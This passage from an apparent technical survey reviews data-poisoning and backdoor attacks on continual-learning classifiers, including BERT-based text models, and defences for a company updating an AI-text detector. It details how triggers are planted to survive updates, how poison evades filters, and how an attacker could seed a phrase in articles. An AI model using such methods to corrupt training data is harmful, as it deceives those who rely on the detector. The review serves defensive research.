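PACOL also barely changes accuracy on the other tasks. With 1% poison on Split MNIST, accuracy on tasks 2 to 5 stays within about 2.5 points of the unattacked network's and is sometimes higher. Accuracy on task 1 falls by 15 points, but the average over all five tasks falls only from 93.6% to 91.0%.

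Liu and Ditzler call the white-box attack the strongest version of PACOL, but their results support this only in part. It holds for generative replay on Rotation MNIST, where 5% poison lowers task 1 accuracy to 83.4% with a white-box attacker and 87.0% with a black-box one. On Split SVHN, the black-box attacker, who crafts the poison on a substitute network, does slightly more damage at every level of poisoning. Keeping a model secret may therefore not protect it much, at least from an attacker who has other samples of the target task, as the grey-box and black-box attackers in these experiments do.

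### Whether filters find the poison

The case for PACOL over label flipping depends on PACOL being harder to detect. Liu and Ditzler tested this with four standard filters on two smaller datasets, one containing only the zeros and ones of Rotation MNIST and the other drawn from the first two tasks of Split CIFAR. They poisoned 1% of a later task and let each filter delete a fixed share of the training set, which they call its budget.

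The $\ell_2$-norm filter deletes the samples farthest from the centre of their class. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the bulk of the data and deletes the samples outside it. An isolation forest splits the data at random and picks out samples that are isolated after only a few splits. The local outlier factor compares how densely packed the data are around a sample and around its neighbours. Each filter can work on the raw pixels or on deep features, here the activations in the network's second-to-last layer after task 1.

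The table shows the share of poisoned samples that each filter caught with a budget of 5%.

| Filter | Rotation MNIST, flipped | Rotation MNIST, PACOL | Split CIFAR, flipped | Split CIFAR, PACOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$-norm, raw pixels | 98.5% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 3.9% |
| $\ell_2$-norm, deep features | 96.4% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 4.5% |
| One-class SVM, deep features | 66.0% | 18.2% | 52.9% | 57.7% |
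| Isolation forest, deep features | 81.7% | 6.8% | 59.4% | 2.6% |
| Local outlier factor, deep features | 29.8% | 7.6% | 16.5% | 2.9% |

A filter that deleted 5% of the images at random would catch 5% of the poison on average, so the first row's 7.8% for PACOL is close to chance. MNIST has about 12,700 zeros and ones in its training set, so there were roughly 126 poisoned images. The filter found about 10 of them, compared with 6 for random deletion, and threw away more than 600 clean images. On Split CIFAR, every filter in the table except the one-class SVM did worse than chance, because they scored the poisoned images as more typical than the clean ones.

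The 98.5% detection rate for flipped samples also overstates how well the filter works. An image of a 0 is far from the average image of a 1 in pixel distance, so the filter easily catches a 0 labelled "1". Pixel distances mean much less in photographs, and on Split CIFAR the same filter caught only about a tenth of the flipped samples. Filters find wrong labels easily when the classes are far apart, much as Wang and colleagues found for linear classifiers.

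Filtering can detect PACOL's poisoned samples too. On Split CIFAR, the one-class SVM caught more than half of them, and a third even with a budget of 1%. The $\ell_2$-norm filter used the same deep features and caught almost nothing, so the poisoned images must have been unusual in some way other than their distance from the class centre. On Rotation MNIST, the SVM caught 18%, which is well above chance but leaves most of the poison in place. A defender who had to choose one filter in advance would have no obvious reason to pick the SVM, since it was among the weaker filters against flipped labels on the digits.

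Liu and Ditzler ran all the filter tests with 1% poison. In their main experiments with generative replay, that amount of PACOL lowered accuracy by about six points on Rotation MNIST and by less than a point and a half on Split CIFAR. An attacker who gets past the filters here therefore doesn't gain much. Raising the share of poison or the limit on changes to each pixel would do more harm but would also leave more to detect.

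### Simulating the next update

Unlike PACOL, *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) doesn't need samples of the task that the network is to forget. The attacker has a copy of the model and the data for the next task, but has no data from earlier tasks and doesn't know which continual-learning method the victim uses. The attack begins by adjusting random images until the model classifies them as members of its old classes. These images then substitute for the missing data.

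The attacker then simulates the victim's next update. They add noise $\delta$ to the new images, take one training step on the result, and measure the loss on the stand-ins. From this they calculate how to change the noise so that the same step would do more harm, and repeat. In symbols, with learning rate $\eta$, they look for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon}\;L_{\text{old}}\Big(\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{new}}(\theta;\,x+\delta)\Big)$$

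PACOL imitates a gradient the attacker already knows is harmful, while this method searches directly for the most harmful one. The simulated step has no penalty term because the attacker doesn't know which one the victim uses, but the noise still works against learners that have one.

Abbasi and colleagues distinguish a reckless attacker, who only wants to cause forgetting, from a cautious one, who also tries to keep accuracy on the new task high in case the victim checks it. In their main experiments, they poison every image in the last task. The next table gives the results for EWC on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes each. "Forgetting" is the average loss of accuracy on the nine earlier tasks, in percentage points, and the other columns give accuracy on clean images from the last task.

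| Noise | Forgetting, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Last task, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Forgetting, $\epsilon=0.3$ | Last task, $\epsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 68.3% | 5.2 | 68.3% |
| Random | 5.1 | 67.0% | 12.2 | 57.5% |
| Cautious attacker | 9.5 | 58.8% | 24.7 | 42.2% |
| Reckless attacker | 12.6 | 51.0% | 29.1 | 25.5% |

The smaller limit, 10% of the brightness range, is the one PACOL had against EWC. Random noise of that size has no effect, so the attack works because of how its noise is designed. At three times the limit, random noise alone more than doubles the forgetting, and the images would be visibly degraded.

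Caution makes the attack less harmful but doesn't make it very hard to notice. At the smaller limit, the cautious attack adds about four points of forgetting and lowers accuracy on the new task by nearly ten points. At the larger limit, accuracy on the new task falls to 42%, and a victim expecting about 68% would almost certainly notice. Results vary for the other learners. With ANCL, a more recent regularisation method, the cautious attack at the smaller limit caused less than one point of forgetting, but accuracy on the new task fell by 20 points. With two others, on CIFAR-100 at the larger limit, the cautious attack caused more forgetting than the reckless one, which suggests that one simulated step only roughly predicts the effect of a full round of training.

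In further tests with EWC, access to the old data hardly mattered. Forgetting was between 28 and 29 points whether the attacker used real images or the better of two kinds of stand-in. Strengthening EWC's penalty reduced the damage slightly but hurt the victim's accuracy so much that Abbasi and colleagues don't consider it a useful defence. Forgetting increased with the share of images poisoned and the size of the noise, and they report that even a small share had a clear effect. The attack became somewhat weaker as the sequence grew longer. In a sequence of 20 tasks, poison in the tenth caused 17.5 points of forgetting and poison in the twentieth caused 14.0, compared with about two points or less without an attack.

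These experiments all use benchmarks of small images. The largest images that Liu and Ditzler or Abbasi and colleagues used are 84 pixels square, and most are 32 or smaller. Both attacks also rely on tiny changes to pixels, and words can't be changed by such small amounts.

### Poison that blocks later learning

An attacker can also target a class the network has not learned yet. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, trained networks on sequences of ten tasks, each adding one new class, and poisoned one task to harm a later one. In their simplest attack, the network is trained on images of the digit two labelled "9" before it receives any real nines, so the label is already associated with twos when the nines arrive. Accuracy on the later class fell by as much as 62 percentage points on MNIST with iCaRL, and by up to 40 points on CIFAR-10 with DER, a method that adds a new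 feature extractor for every task.

Those are the largest drops among the attacks aimed at a later class, but the attacker relabelled every image in the poisoned task, so anyone who looked at one of them would detect the attack. The result also depends on new labels being added over time. A text detector keeps the same two labels, so an attacker would have to achieve the effect another way.

Kluss and Bunzel also tried subtler attacks, which leave the labels unchanged and slightly alter fewer than half of a task's images. Attacks meant to stop the network from learning the *next* class mostly failed. Accuracy on that class often stayed about the same, and in several cases it rose, once by more than 20 points. Accuracy fell instead on the class whose images the attacker had altered, by up to 70 points. Other attacks altered the new class itself and reduced accuracy on it to nearly zero, which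 a victim would notice at once when testing the network on clean images of that class.

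## Experiments with hidden triggers that survive later updates

Most of the attacks above lower accuracy on clean images, so a company that keeps some samples from each task can find the damage by testing on them. A backdoor doesn't show up in such a test, because clean samples don't contain the trigger. But in continual learning, the trigger may work only on the task in which the attacker planted it, and later updates may erase the backdoor. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers tested both possibilities on images and, to a small extent, on text.

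### Triggers that work on an earlier task

In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners through Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) attacked a small network that learned five tasks with EWC. They targeted task 1, which the network had already learned from clean data. They added a grey 3×3-pixel square to the bottom right corner of 1% of a later task's training images and gave those images a wrong label. They used no images from task 1.

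The square looks the same whatever else the image shows. The network learns, for example, that a square in the corner means "0", and nothing in its training limits that rule to the new task. EWC's penalty can then preserve the rule during the next update.

Umer and colleagues call this a false memory and describe the effect as forgetting, but the network still classified clean task 1 images accurately. They tested it on permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels differently. With poison in tasks 2 to 5, accuracy on clean task 1 images was 98.0%, compared with 97.8% without an attack. When half of the task 1 test images carried the square, accuracy fell to 68.6%. If accuracy on the unmarked half was still 98%, accuracy on the marked half was about 39%.

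Poisoning fewer updates had much less effect. When only the last task was poisoned, the same calculation gives 85% on marked images, far from the "complete control" the paper claims. On Split MNIST, however, the figure was about 54%, little better than guessing, whether the attacker poisoned one update or four.

A year later, *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) reported much stronger results with a trigger that people can't see. The trigger is a faint frame around the digit, made by raising black pixels from 0 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Umer and Polikar poisoned 1% of the data in each of the four later tasks of Rotation MNIST, labeling the poisoned images "0", and then put the frame on every task 1 test image except the zeros. The table shows accuracy on task 1.

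| Learner | No attack | Trigger on all digits except 0 |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 88.2% | 9.7% |
| Online EWC | 87.1% | 9.7% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 88.3% | 11.1% |
| Generative replay | 95.5% | 11.6% |
| Generative replay with distillation | 96.8% | 10.5% |

Online EWC and synaptic intelligence are regularisation methods that calculate each parameter's importance differently. About a tenth of the test images are zeros, so an accuracy near 10% means the network classified almost every marked image as a zero. Accuracy on the other four tasks barely changed.

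The attack on replay needed more access because a replay learner keeps training on clean imitations of task 1. The attacker had to add the trigger to real task 1 images and mix them into the data for later tasks. The trigger is also unusually easy to learn on MNIST because the background is almost uniformly black, so a network that takes exact pixel values as input can detect even a faint frame.

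In all of these experiments, the attacker poisoned the last update. The results show that a trigger can carry over to an earlier task, but they don't show that it survives later training on clean data.

### Why clean updates might erase a trigger

In a linear classifier, training on clean data might never erase a trigger. The gradient for each weight is $(p-y)\,x$, so if the trigger uses an input that is zero in every clean sample, clean training doesn't change that input's weight. In a deep network, the trigger's signal also passes through later layers that process ordinary features. Clean training changes those layers, so the signal may no longer lead to the attacker's label.

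In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three existing types of backdoor in the first of five Split CIFAR-10 tasks. They updated the network using learning without forgetting, a method that trains the updated network to match the old network's predictions. The triggers weakened as the network learned more tasks, and the attacks failed after two or three new tasks. For one image of a dog, heat maps showed the network relying first on the trigger and later on the dog's face.

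The three attacks still succeeded 73% to 75% of the time on average over the five tasks, so Guo and colleagues go too far in concluding that existing backdoors are ineffective in continual learning. An attacker who can poison every update also has less need for a trigger that lasts. Someone who publishes articles for the example company to collect could publish more of them each quarter.

### Hiding a trigger in stable neurons

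Guo and colleagues designed two attacks to make the trigger last. In the blind attack, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the training loss, perhaps in a public repository that the victim copies. At each task, the code adds the trigger to a few samples and trains the network to misclassify them. The attacker never sees the data. In the latent attack, the attacker controls the training of only one task, and the victim trains the network on all the others with clean data and untampered code.

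The latent attacker estimates how much each neuron matters for that task, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix as EWC does, and selects most of the top 2%. They shift the weights of these neurons slightly and train the network to minimise

$$L(x^{+},y^{+})+\max\big(0,\;L(x,y)-\varepsilon\big)$$

where $x^{+}$ is a sample with the trigger, $y^{+}$ is the attacker's label, and $(x,y)$ is a clean sample with its correct label. The second term is zero while the loss on clean samples stays below $\varepsilon$, so training concentrates on the backdoor unless ordinary accuracy starts to suffer.

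Later tasks change these neurons very little. In one network that learned by replay, 200 important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and 200 random ones by 0.36. A trigger planted in random neurons failed from the second task onwards. The next table gives results for Split CIFAR-10 on ResNet-18, a standard image network, with the trigger in 5% of the first task's images. "Success" is the share of triggered images that the network puts in the attacker's class.

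| Learner | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, latent attack | Success, latent attack | Success, blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 86% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 81% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Learning without forgetting | 88% | 83% | 90% | 95% |
| Context-dependent gating | 86% | 78% | 82% | 89% |
| Generative replay | 64% | 63% | 89% | 94% |
| A-GEM (stored samples) | 91% | 88% | 93% | 92% |

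The latent attack also faded slowly over longer sequences. With EWC on ten permuted MNIST tasks, its success rate stayed between 81% and 97% wherever in the sequence the attack began, and fell by less than 1.4 points per task on average. However, the attack lowered clean accuracy by one to eight points in the table, which a careful victim might notice.

Guo and colleagues attribute the neurons' stability to different tasks relying on largely different neurons. No two tasks they measured overlapped by more than 6.4%. A text detector makes the same distinction every quarter, so its tasks probably overlap more, and later updates may disturb the trigger more. However, the attack succeeded on permuted MNIST, where the ten possible answers also stay the same, which is some evidence against this.

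The researchers tested the attack against two defences, using one learner and one dataset. SentiNet looks for the part of an image that determines the prediction and checks whether pasting it onto other images produces the same label. I-BAU searches for small changes to the input that cause errors and retrains the network to resist them. The attack's success rate fell only from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and to 88% with I-BAU. But the attackers knew which defence they faced and had added a term to the training loss to evade it, so the results don't show that the attack would evade either defence without that term.

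Someone who can only supply text cannot carry out either attack. The latent attack could still affect a company that builds its detector on a language model downloaded from a public site, because whoever trained that model may have planted a trigger in it.

### Poisoning a model whose main network is frozen

Many newer continual learners leave a large pre-trained network unchanged and learn only small sets of numbers called prompts, which they feed in with each input. Typically, the learner selects the prompts that best match the image. *Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024) showed that an attacker can plant a lasting trigger in such a model with poisoned data alone. The attacker supplies images for one class, can't change their labels and has no access to the victim's model. They alter at most 25 images, or 0.1% of the training data in the main experiments.

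The attacker trains a substitute learner on public images and looks for a faint pattern that makes the learner choose the target class. To simulate later updates, the attacker then updates the substitute's prompts on new data, adjusts the pattern so that it works again, and repeats this for up to ten rounds.

A pattern optimised in this way may fool any model, including one that the attacker never poisoned, which would be evasion rather than poisoning. Patterns optimised with the usual loss function, cross-entropy over all classes, fooled clean models between 34% and 97% of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues scored the target class separately from the others, the rate fell to zero, so the poisoned images must account for the final attack's success.

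The victim models learned ImageNet-R, a set of images in 200 classes, as a sequence of tasks. With five tasks, the trigger worked at least 98% of the time against all six learners tested. With 20 tasks, it still worked at least 93% of the time against five of them. The exception was CODA-Prompt, where it worked 71% of the time. CODA-Prompt combines all its prompts for every image, so clean prompts dilute the effect. Accuracy on clean images changed by about a percentage point or less. The attackers made the trigger pattern three times stronger at test time than in the poisoned images, which is common in this research but makes the pattern easier to see.

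Simulating the updates and changing the loss function made the attack much more successful. On a set of bird photographs, an earlier attack without either step succeeded about 14% of the time against one learner, while the new attack succeeded almost every time.

The backdoor passed two standard checks, and ordinary retraining on 1,200 stored clean images left its success rate at 97% or higher. Feature shift tuning, which resets the final layer and pushes it away from its old weights during retraining, removed the backdoor completely. With the same number of stored images, it also lowered clean accuracy from about 62% to between 54% and 57%. Nguyen and colleagues consider the method impractical, partly because the victim must store data from every task. A company that already keeps old text of known origin might accept the lower accuracy if it had reason to suspect a backdoor.

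### When replay loses the trigger

A trigger that disappears can also help the attacker. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) describe the attack on generators from their 2022 paper more fully in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*. A small network creates the trigger for each mislabelled image. The classifier learns to associate these triggers with the wrong labels, so it still classifies clean images correctly during the current task.

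The victim's generator also learns the wrong labels, but it loses most of the triggers because they depend on each image in a complicated way. At the next update, the classifier therefore trains on generated images with wrong labels but no trigger, and it begins to misclassify clean images from the old task.

Kang and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing their triggers with a fixed white square. The generator reproduced the square about as often as it appeared in the training data. When 90% of the training images carried the variable triggers, only about 40% of the generated images did. The generator easily reproduced shapes with random colours and positions, so random variation alone wasn't enough to make a trigger hard to reproduce.

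On Split MNIST, when 25% of the images had wrong labels and triggers, accuracy stayed near 100% on each current task but fell to around 25% on past tasks. With 5% of the images poisoned, past-task accuracy stayed above 70%. In another test at 5%, the attacker's substitute classifier had a different design from the victim's, and past-task accuracy fell from 90% to 35%. That mismatch should have weakened the attack, so the attack's strength may vary a lot between set-ups. Filtering the generated images with a one-class SVM helped a little, but past-task accuracy still fell below 50%.

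These shares are much larger than the 1% in the false-memory experiments. The attacker also needs a generator that loses the trigger but keeps the label. It is an open question whether a language model that imitates old training text would do this.

### Triggers in text classifiers

Text classifiers can learn backdoors too. The simplest triggers are rare words or fixed sentences, which a reader may notice. Earlier researchers made subtler ones by using a language model to rewrite texts in the style of the Bible or with an unusual sentence structure.

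Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, use common words such as "just" and "really" instead. The attacker poisons only texts that already have the target label, and leaves the label unchanged. A language model suggests places where a chosen word would fit naturally, and the attacker adds it there until the word becomes a sign of that label. If a word appears in $f$ texts, a share $\hat p$ of which have the target label, compared with a share $p_0$ of all texts, the strength of the association is

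$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/f}}$$

Suppose half of all texts have the target label, and a word appears in 200 texts with that label and 200 without it. Adding the word to 50 more target texts raises $z$ from 0 to about 2.4. The attacker repeats this with other words, and later adds as many of them as possible to a text they want the classifier to misjudge. Gupta and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data for BERT, a language model from 2018, on four tasks that included film reviews and hate speech. They report that their attack was much more effective than the style and sentence-structure triggers. They trained each classifier only once, so the experiments don't test whether the backdoor survives updates.

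Guo and colleagues tested this on text. They trained a BERT-based classifier on ten pairs of newsgroup topics and used the latent attack to plant a trigger in the first pair. The trigger was the name of a baseball player, Ray Lankford, placed at the end of a sentence about hockey to make the classifier label it "baseball". The attack worked 93.4% of the time on average and 85% at the last task. The name might also make a clean classifier more likely to choose "baseball", so the backdoor may not account for all of these successes. The learner also used a different set of neurons for each task, which probably helped to preserve the trigger.

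No one seems to have tested whether a hidden trigger survives updates to a text detector, although an attacker could easily supply the trigger by putting the same odd phrase in many articles that the example company will label as human. A clean-label attack is harder to define for text detectors, because if a language model rewrites a human text to add the trigger, the result is partly AI-generated and the label "human" is no longer clearly correct. The attacker could avoid this problem by adding the phrase by hand.

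## Why poisoned updates are hard to spot

The example company can inspect new data before training and test the updated detector before release, but both checks can miss poison. New data is supposed to differ from old data, so novelty doesn't prove an attack. The company may no longer have the old data it needs to re-test earlier tasks, and accuracy on those tasks can fall while accuracy on the current one stays high. Damage can also build up over several updates before any test shows it.

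### Genuine change and false change

Researchers who study data streams call a change in the data over time concept drift. They often pair a classifier with a drift detector, a program that tracks the classifier's errors or simple statistics of the incoming data. When these change enough, the system replaces the classifier with one trained on recent data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2023) point out in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection Under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that an attacker can exploit this by sending false data that resembles a genuine change.

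An instance-based attack adds individual corrupted samples, such as ones with flipped labels, which slow the classifier's adaptation to a real change or make the classifier fit noise. A concept-based attack adds samples that are consistent with one another, so they look like a new kind of data and pass filters that search for outliers. The classifier may then adapt to a change that never happened. The attacker can also send more data of the old kind during a real change, so that the classifier fails to adapt.

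Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams, half of them artificial. They either flipped 5% to 25% of the labels or inserted up to 100 false concepts of 250 samples each. The detectors handled 10% flipped labels, but at higher levels the classifier's accuracy was often close to chance. With enough false concepts, accuracy fell below chance for all five detectors.

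Their own drift detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data. It signals a change when the trend in its reconstruction error shifts. To resist poison, it gives less weight to samples with extreme losses and includes a model of noise that can switch off corrupted inputs. Accuracy fell much less with this detector and did not drop sharply even with 25% of the labels flipped. However, the attacker in these tests flipped labels at random and did not try to evade the new detector.

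Korycki and Krawczyk tell the two kinds of change apart by assuming that genuine change becomes increasingly common in the stream, while attacks are intermittent and make up a small part of it. That assumption may be wrong for text. AI-generated text could enter the human pool steadily and in growing amounts, while a new language model's output could arrive suddenly as a group of similar texts. The company might then mistake the contamination for genuine change and the new model's output for an attack.

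### Poison that looks ordinary

Filters that search for unusual samples can miss poison that resembles clean data. They missed most of PACOL's altered images, and *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) found a similar weakness with data closer to text. Each training sample pairs a description of a programming task with Python code that performs it. The attacker leaves the description unchanged and replaces secure code with insecure code that does the same job. The attack uses no trigger, so the poisoned samples share no added word or pattern.

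Improta trained three code-generating models on about 1,200 samples, up to 20% of them poisoned, and tried two filters based on the models' internal representations. Spectral signatures finds the directions in which the representations vary most and flags the samples farthest along them. Activation clustering splits the last hidden layer's activations into two groups and treats one as poison. Researchers developed both methods to find backdoors, where a shared trigger can make poisoned samples distinguishable from clean ones.

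When 5% of the data was poisoned, the spectral signatures filter flagged about a tenth of the samples. It caught 28% of the poison for CodeT5+ but only 10% and 8% for the other two models, and flagging a tenth of the samples at random would have caught 10%. Activation clustering was erratic. On a clean training set for CodeT5+, one version flagged 61% of the samples and another flagged 1%.

Semgrep, a program that scans code for known security flaws, did better. At a 5% poisoning rate, it caught 35 of the 60 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. Its rules describe insecure code directly, so it can find poisoned samples that aren't otherwise unusual.

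The filters may have failed partly for reasons specific to this task. For spectral signatures, Improta used representations from the encoder, the part of the model that processes the description, and the attacker hadn't changed the description. A text detector processes the poisoned text itself. If the poison is ordinary AI-generated text labelled "human", last quarter's detector may well represent it differently from human writing. But a filter built on that detector would probably miss texts that are already hard for the detector to classify, such as the output of a new language model.

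### One poisoned task can damage the others

A company can test the model after an update instead of judging the data, but it then needs test samples for every task that the update may have damaged. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied how far the damage from poisoning one task can spread. Their attacker supplies the data for a single task and has no access to the model or to other tasks' data. The attacker leaves the labels correct and only applies standard image corruptions, such as blur, noise or heavy compression, without searching for the most harmful change.

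The basic attack blurs every image in the task. The "bait" attack blurs every image in half of the classes and leaves the rest sharp, so the network can use blur to separate the two groups and has less need to learn what the objects look like.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, with poison in task 3. The figures are for clean test images after all five tasks. In joint training, the network learns all ten classes at once.

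| Training method | Attack | Tasks 1–2 | Task 3 | Tasks 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | None | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| Joint training | Bait | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | None | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| Learning without forgetting | All images blurred | 59.1% | 39.9% | 65.4% |
| Learning without forgetting | Bait | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |
| EWC | None | 11.6% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
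| EWC | All images blurred | 15.0% | 4.2% | 29.5% |
| EWC | Bait | 3.7% | 16.7% | 24.9% |

Joint training confines the damage to the poisoned task because the training data always includes clean images of the other classes. With the learning-without-forgetting method, however, the bait attack lowered accuracy more on the other tasks, by 18.5 points on earlier ones and 13.7 on later ones, than on the poisoned task, where it fell by 8.3.

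The EWC results are much less informative, because EWC had forgotten most of the earlier tasks without any attack. Blurring every image even raised its accuracy on the other four tasks. On CIFAR-100, the attacks lowered EWC's overall accuracy by only one to three points, so "devastating" in the paper's title describes the results for learning without forgetting better than those for EWC.

Blurring every image can do more damage than the bait attack, as it did on Tiny ImageNet, a set of larger images with 20 classes in the poisoned task. There, blurring lowered accuracy on earlier tasks from 23.0% to 12.5% and on later tasks from 65.9% to 58.6%.

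Both attacks do serious harm only if the attacker corrupts nearly every image in the targeted classes. On CIFAR-100, blurring 80% of the images in half of the classes did much less harm than blurring 100%. Storing 2,000 images from earlier tasks removed almost all the damage to other tasks, although in this experiment the stored images were certain to be clean when the attack came.

An attacker who publishes articles for the example company to collect is unlikely to supply nearly all of a quarter's human text. But the company could cause the same problem by accident if it took all of that text from one website, because the detector might learn to recognise the site's formatting instead of human writing.

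### Test samples with the same poison

Developers usually test a new model on part of the new data held out from training. If the attacker supplied the new data, the test samples are poisoned too. Pawlak and colleagues found that accuracy on these samples looked reasonable even when accuracy on clean images was much lower. On CIFAR-100, the bait attack reduced the accuracy of a model trained with Learning without Forgetting from 79% to 52% on clean images of the new task. The developer has no clean images to measure this drop and can't know in advance what accuracy to expect on a new task.

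For a text detector, such a test can make the damaged version look better. Suppose 5% of the new human pool is really AI-generated. A detector that correctly flags all of those texts and no others will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 5%, while one that has learned to pass them will appear to have a rate of zero. If the company releases the version with the lower measured rate, it will choose the damaged one.

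### Measuring how much an update changes the network

Pawlak and colleagues therefore propose a check that doesn't use accuracy. The developer saves a copy of the network before each update and measures how much the update has changed it. If the change is too large, the developer restores the copy and skips the task.

They base the measure on task vectors. The term usually means the difference between a model's parameters after and before training on a task, but their algorithm compares activations instead. It runs the new task's data through both versions of the network and averages the activations in each layer. If $\bar a_l$ is the average for layer $l$, the total change up to layer $k$ is

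$$c_k=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\big\|\bar a_l^{\,\text{after}}-\bar a_l^{\,\text{before}}\big\|_2$$

On a graph of $c_k$ against $k$, the score is the angle of the straight line from the first layer's value to the last layer's. A larger total change after the first layer makes the line steeper, and poisoned tasks usually produce steeper lines than clean ones. To set the threshold, the developer trains several times with different random seeds on an early task known to be clean, and picks a high value from the resulting angles.

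The next table shows how four thresholds performed on CIFAR-100 tasks of ten classes each.

| Threshold | Caught, all images blurred | Caught, bait | Clean tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clean angle | 80% | 60% | 2.2% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2.2% |
| Highest angle minus interquartile range | 95% | 70% | 8.9% |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20.0% |

Pawlak and colleagues state that 92% of the test tasks were clean, but the percentages they report fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones. If those counts are right, the 90th-percentile threshold caught 14 of 20 bait attacks and gave one false alarm. With so few tasks, the true rates could be quite different.

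An alarm is also less likely to be real when fewer updates are poisoned. If 8 in every 100 updates contained a bait attack, the 75th-percentile threshold would catch about 6 of them and wrongly reject about 18 clean updates, so about one in four alarms would be real, compared with about three in four at the 90th-percentile threshold.

These clean tasks all came from one image collection and probably changed the network by similar amounts. This method, like Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification, could wrongly flag the arrival of a new generation of language models as an attack. It might also miss an attack as subtle as PACOL.

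### Re-testing on stored texts

A company that has kept old texts can measure forgetting directly. Suppose it has 1,000 AI-generated texts from earlier quarters and its detector misses 5% of them. The standard error of the miss rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{1000}}\approx 0.0069$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. If an update raises the miss rate to 8% on texts of every kind, the increase is more than four standard errors, and the company will notice it.

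Now suppose the update harms detection of text from only one language model, which wrote 20 of the texts. The miss rate on those 20 rises from 5% to 50%, so the detector misses ten instead of one. Across all 1,000 texts, misses rise from 50 to 59, or from 5% to 5.9%. This increase is only 1.3 standard errors, so it looks like noise.

Comparing the old and new verdicts text by text may not help much, because ordinary updates change some verdicts too. Suppose a harmless update makes the detector miss about 25 texts that it used to catch and catch about 25 that it used to miss. If those changes are independent, the total number of misses will typically shift by about seven by chance, so nine extra misses still wouldn't be unusual.

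Testing the 20 texts separately makes the damage obvious. If the true miss rate were still 5%, the chance of ten or more misses would be about one in 90 million. But the company can run this test only if someone kept those texts and recorded which model wrote them.

Testing many small groups also produces false alarms. If the company splits its 1,000 texts into 50 groups of 20 and investigates every group with at least four misses, it will investigate 0.8 undamaged groups per re-test on average. Raising the limit to six misses cuts false alarms to about one in 60 re-tests. The company would still have a 98% chance of catching a group whose miss rate had risen to 50%, but only about a 20% chance if the rate had risen to 20%. Finding weaker damage reliably takes more texts from each language model.

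### Damage that appears later

A re-test right after an update can also come too early to reveal the damage. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that delays the visible damage. The victim model trains on a continuous stream of data, taking a small step after each batch, while a monitor tracks accuracy. If an attacker does as much harm as possible at every step, accuracy falls gradually and the monitor has time to stop the training.

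Their attacker instead uses many steps to make the model sensitive to one later batch, which they call the trigger batch. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, this batch does its damage when the model trains on it.

One training step on a batch $S$, with learning rate $\beta$, changes the loss on validation data $V$ by approximately

$$-\beta\;\nabla_\theta L(V;\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L(S;\theta)$$

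Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. During preparation, which Pang and colleagues call the accumulative phase, the attacker alters the training data to move the parameters $\theta$ to a point where the product is strongly negative for the trigger batch, while keeping the current loss on $V$ from rising much. With $\beta = 0.1$, a product of $1$ lowers the loss by about 0.1, while a product of $-10$ raises it by about 1.

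In the paper's most striking result, a network trained on CIFAR-10 still had 82.1% accuracy after 1,000 steps of preparation. One more step, on a clean trigger batch, reduced it to 27.7%. Without preparation, a poisoned batch lowered accuracy only from 83.4% to 72.1%. But this experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in their gradients. The attacker changed the gradients directly, which someone who only supplies data can't do.

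The effect was much smaller when the attacker could change only the images, by at most 10% of the brightness range. A poisoned batch lowered accuracy by 2.9 points without preparation, 6.9 points with it, and 11.0 points when the attacker also kept improving the trigger batch during the preparation. In a separate test, altering only a tenth of each batch still lowered accuracy by 6.2 points.

The preparation lowered accuracy from 83.4% to about 81% before the trigger batch arrived. A careful monitor could detect this drop, since the standard error on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is only about 0.4 points. The attack stays hidden only if the monitor accepts changes of that size as part of normal training.

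Pang and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, which limits how much any gradient can change the model. In the federated experiment, the tightest limit kept accuracy at 81.0% after the trigger batch, but clipping slows ordinary learning. Zhu, Guo and colleagues later responded to the attack in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), arguing that poisoned and clean samples in such a stream look too similar for existing defences to separate. Their method instead uses changes in the model's outputs to identify the poison.

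An outsider probably couldn't carry out this attack on the example company. The attacker needs the model's current parameters at every step and has to control when the trigger batch arrives, but the company trains privately on a whole quarter's text, presumably in random order.

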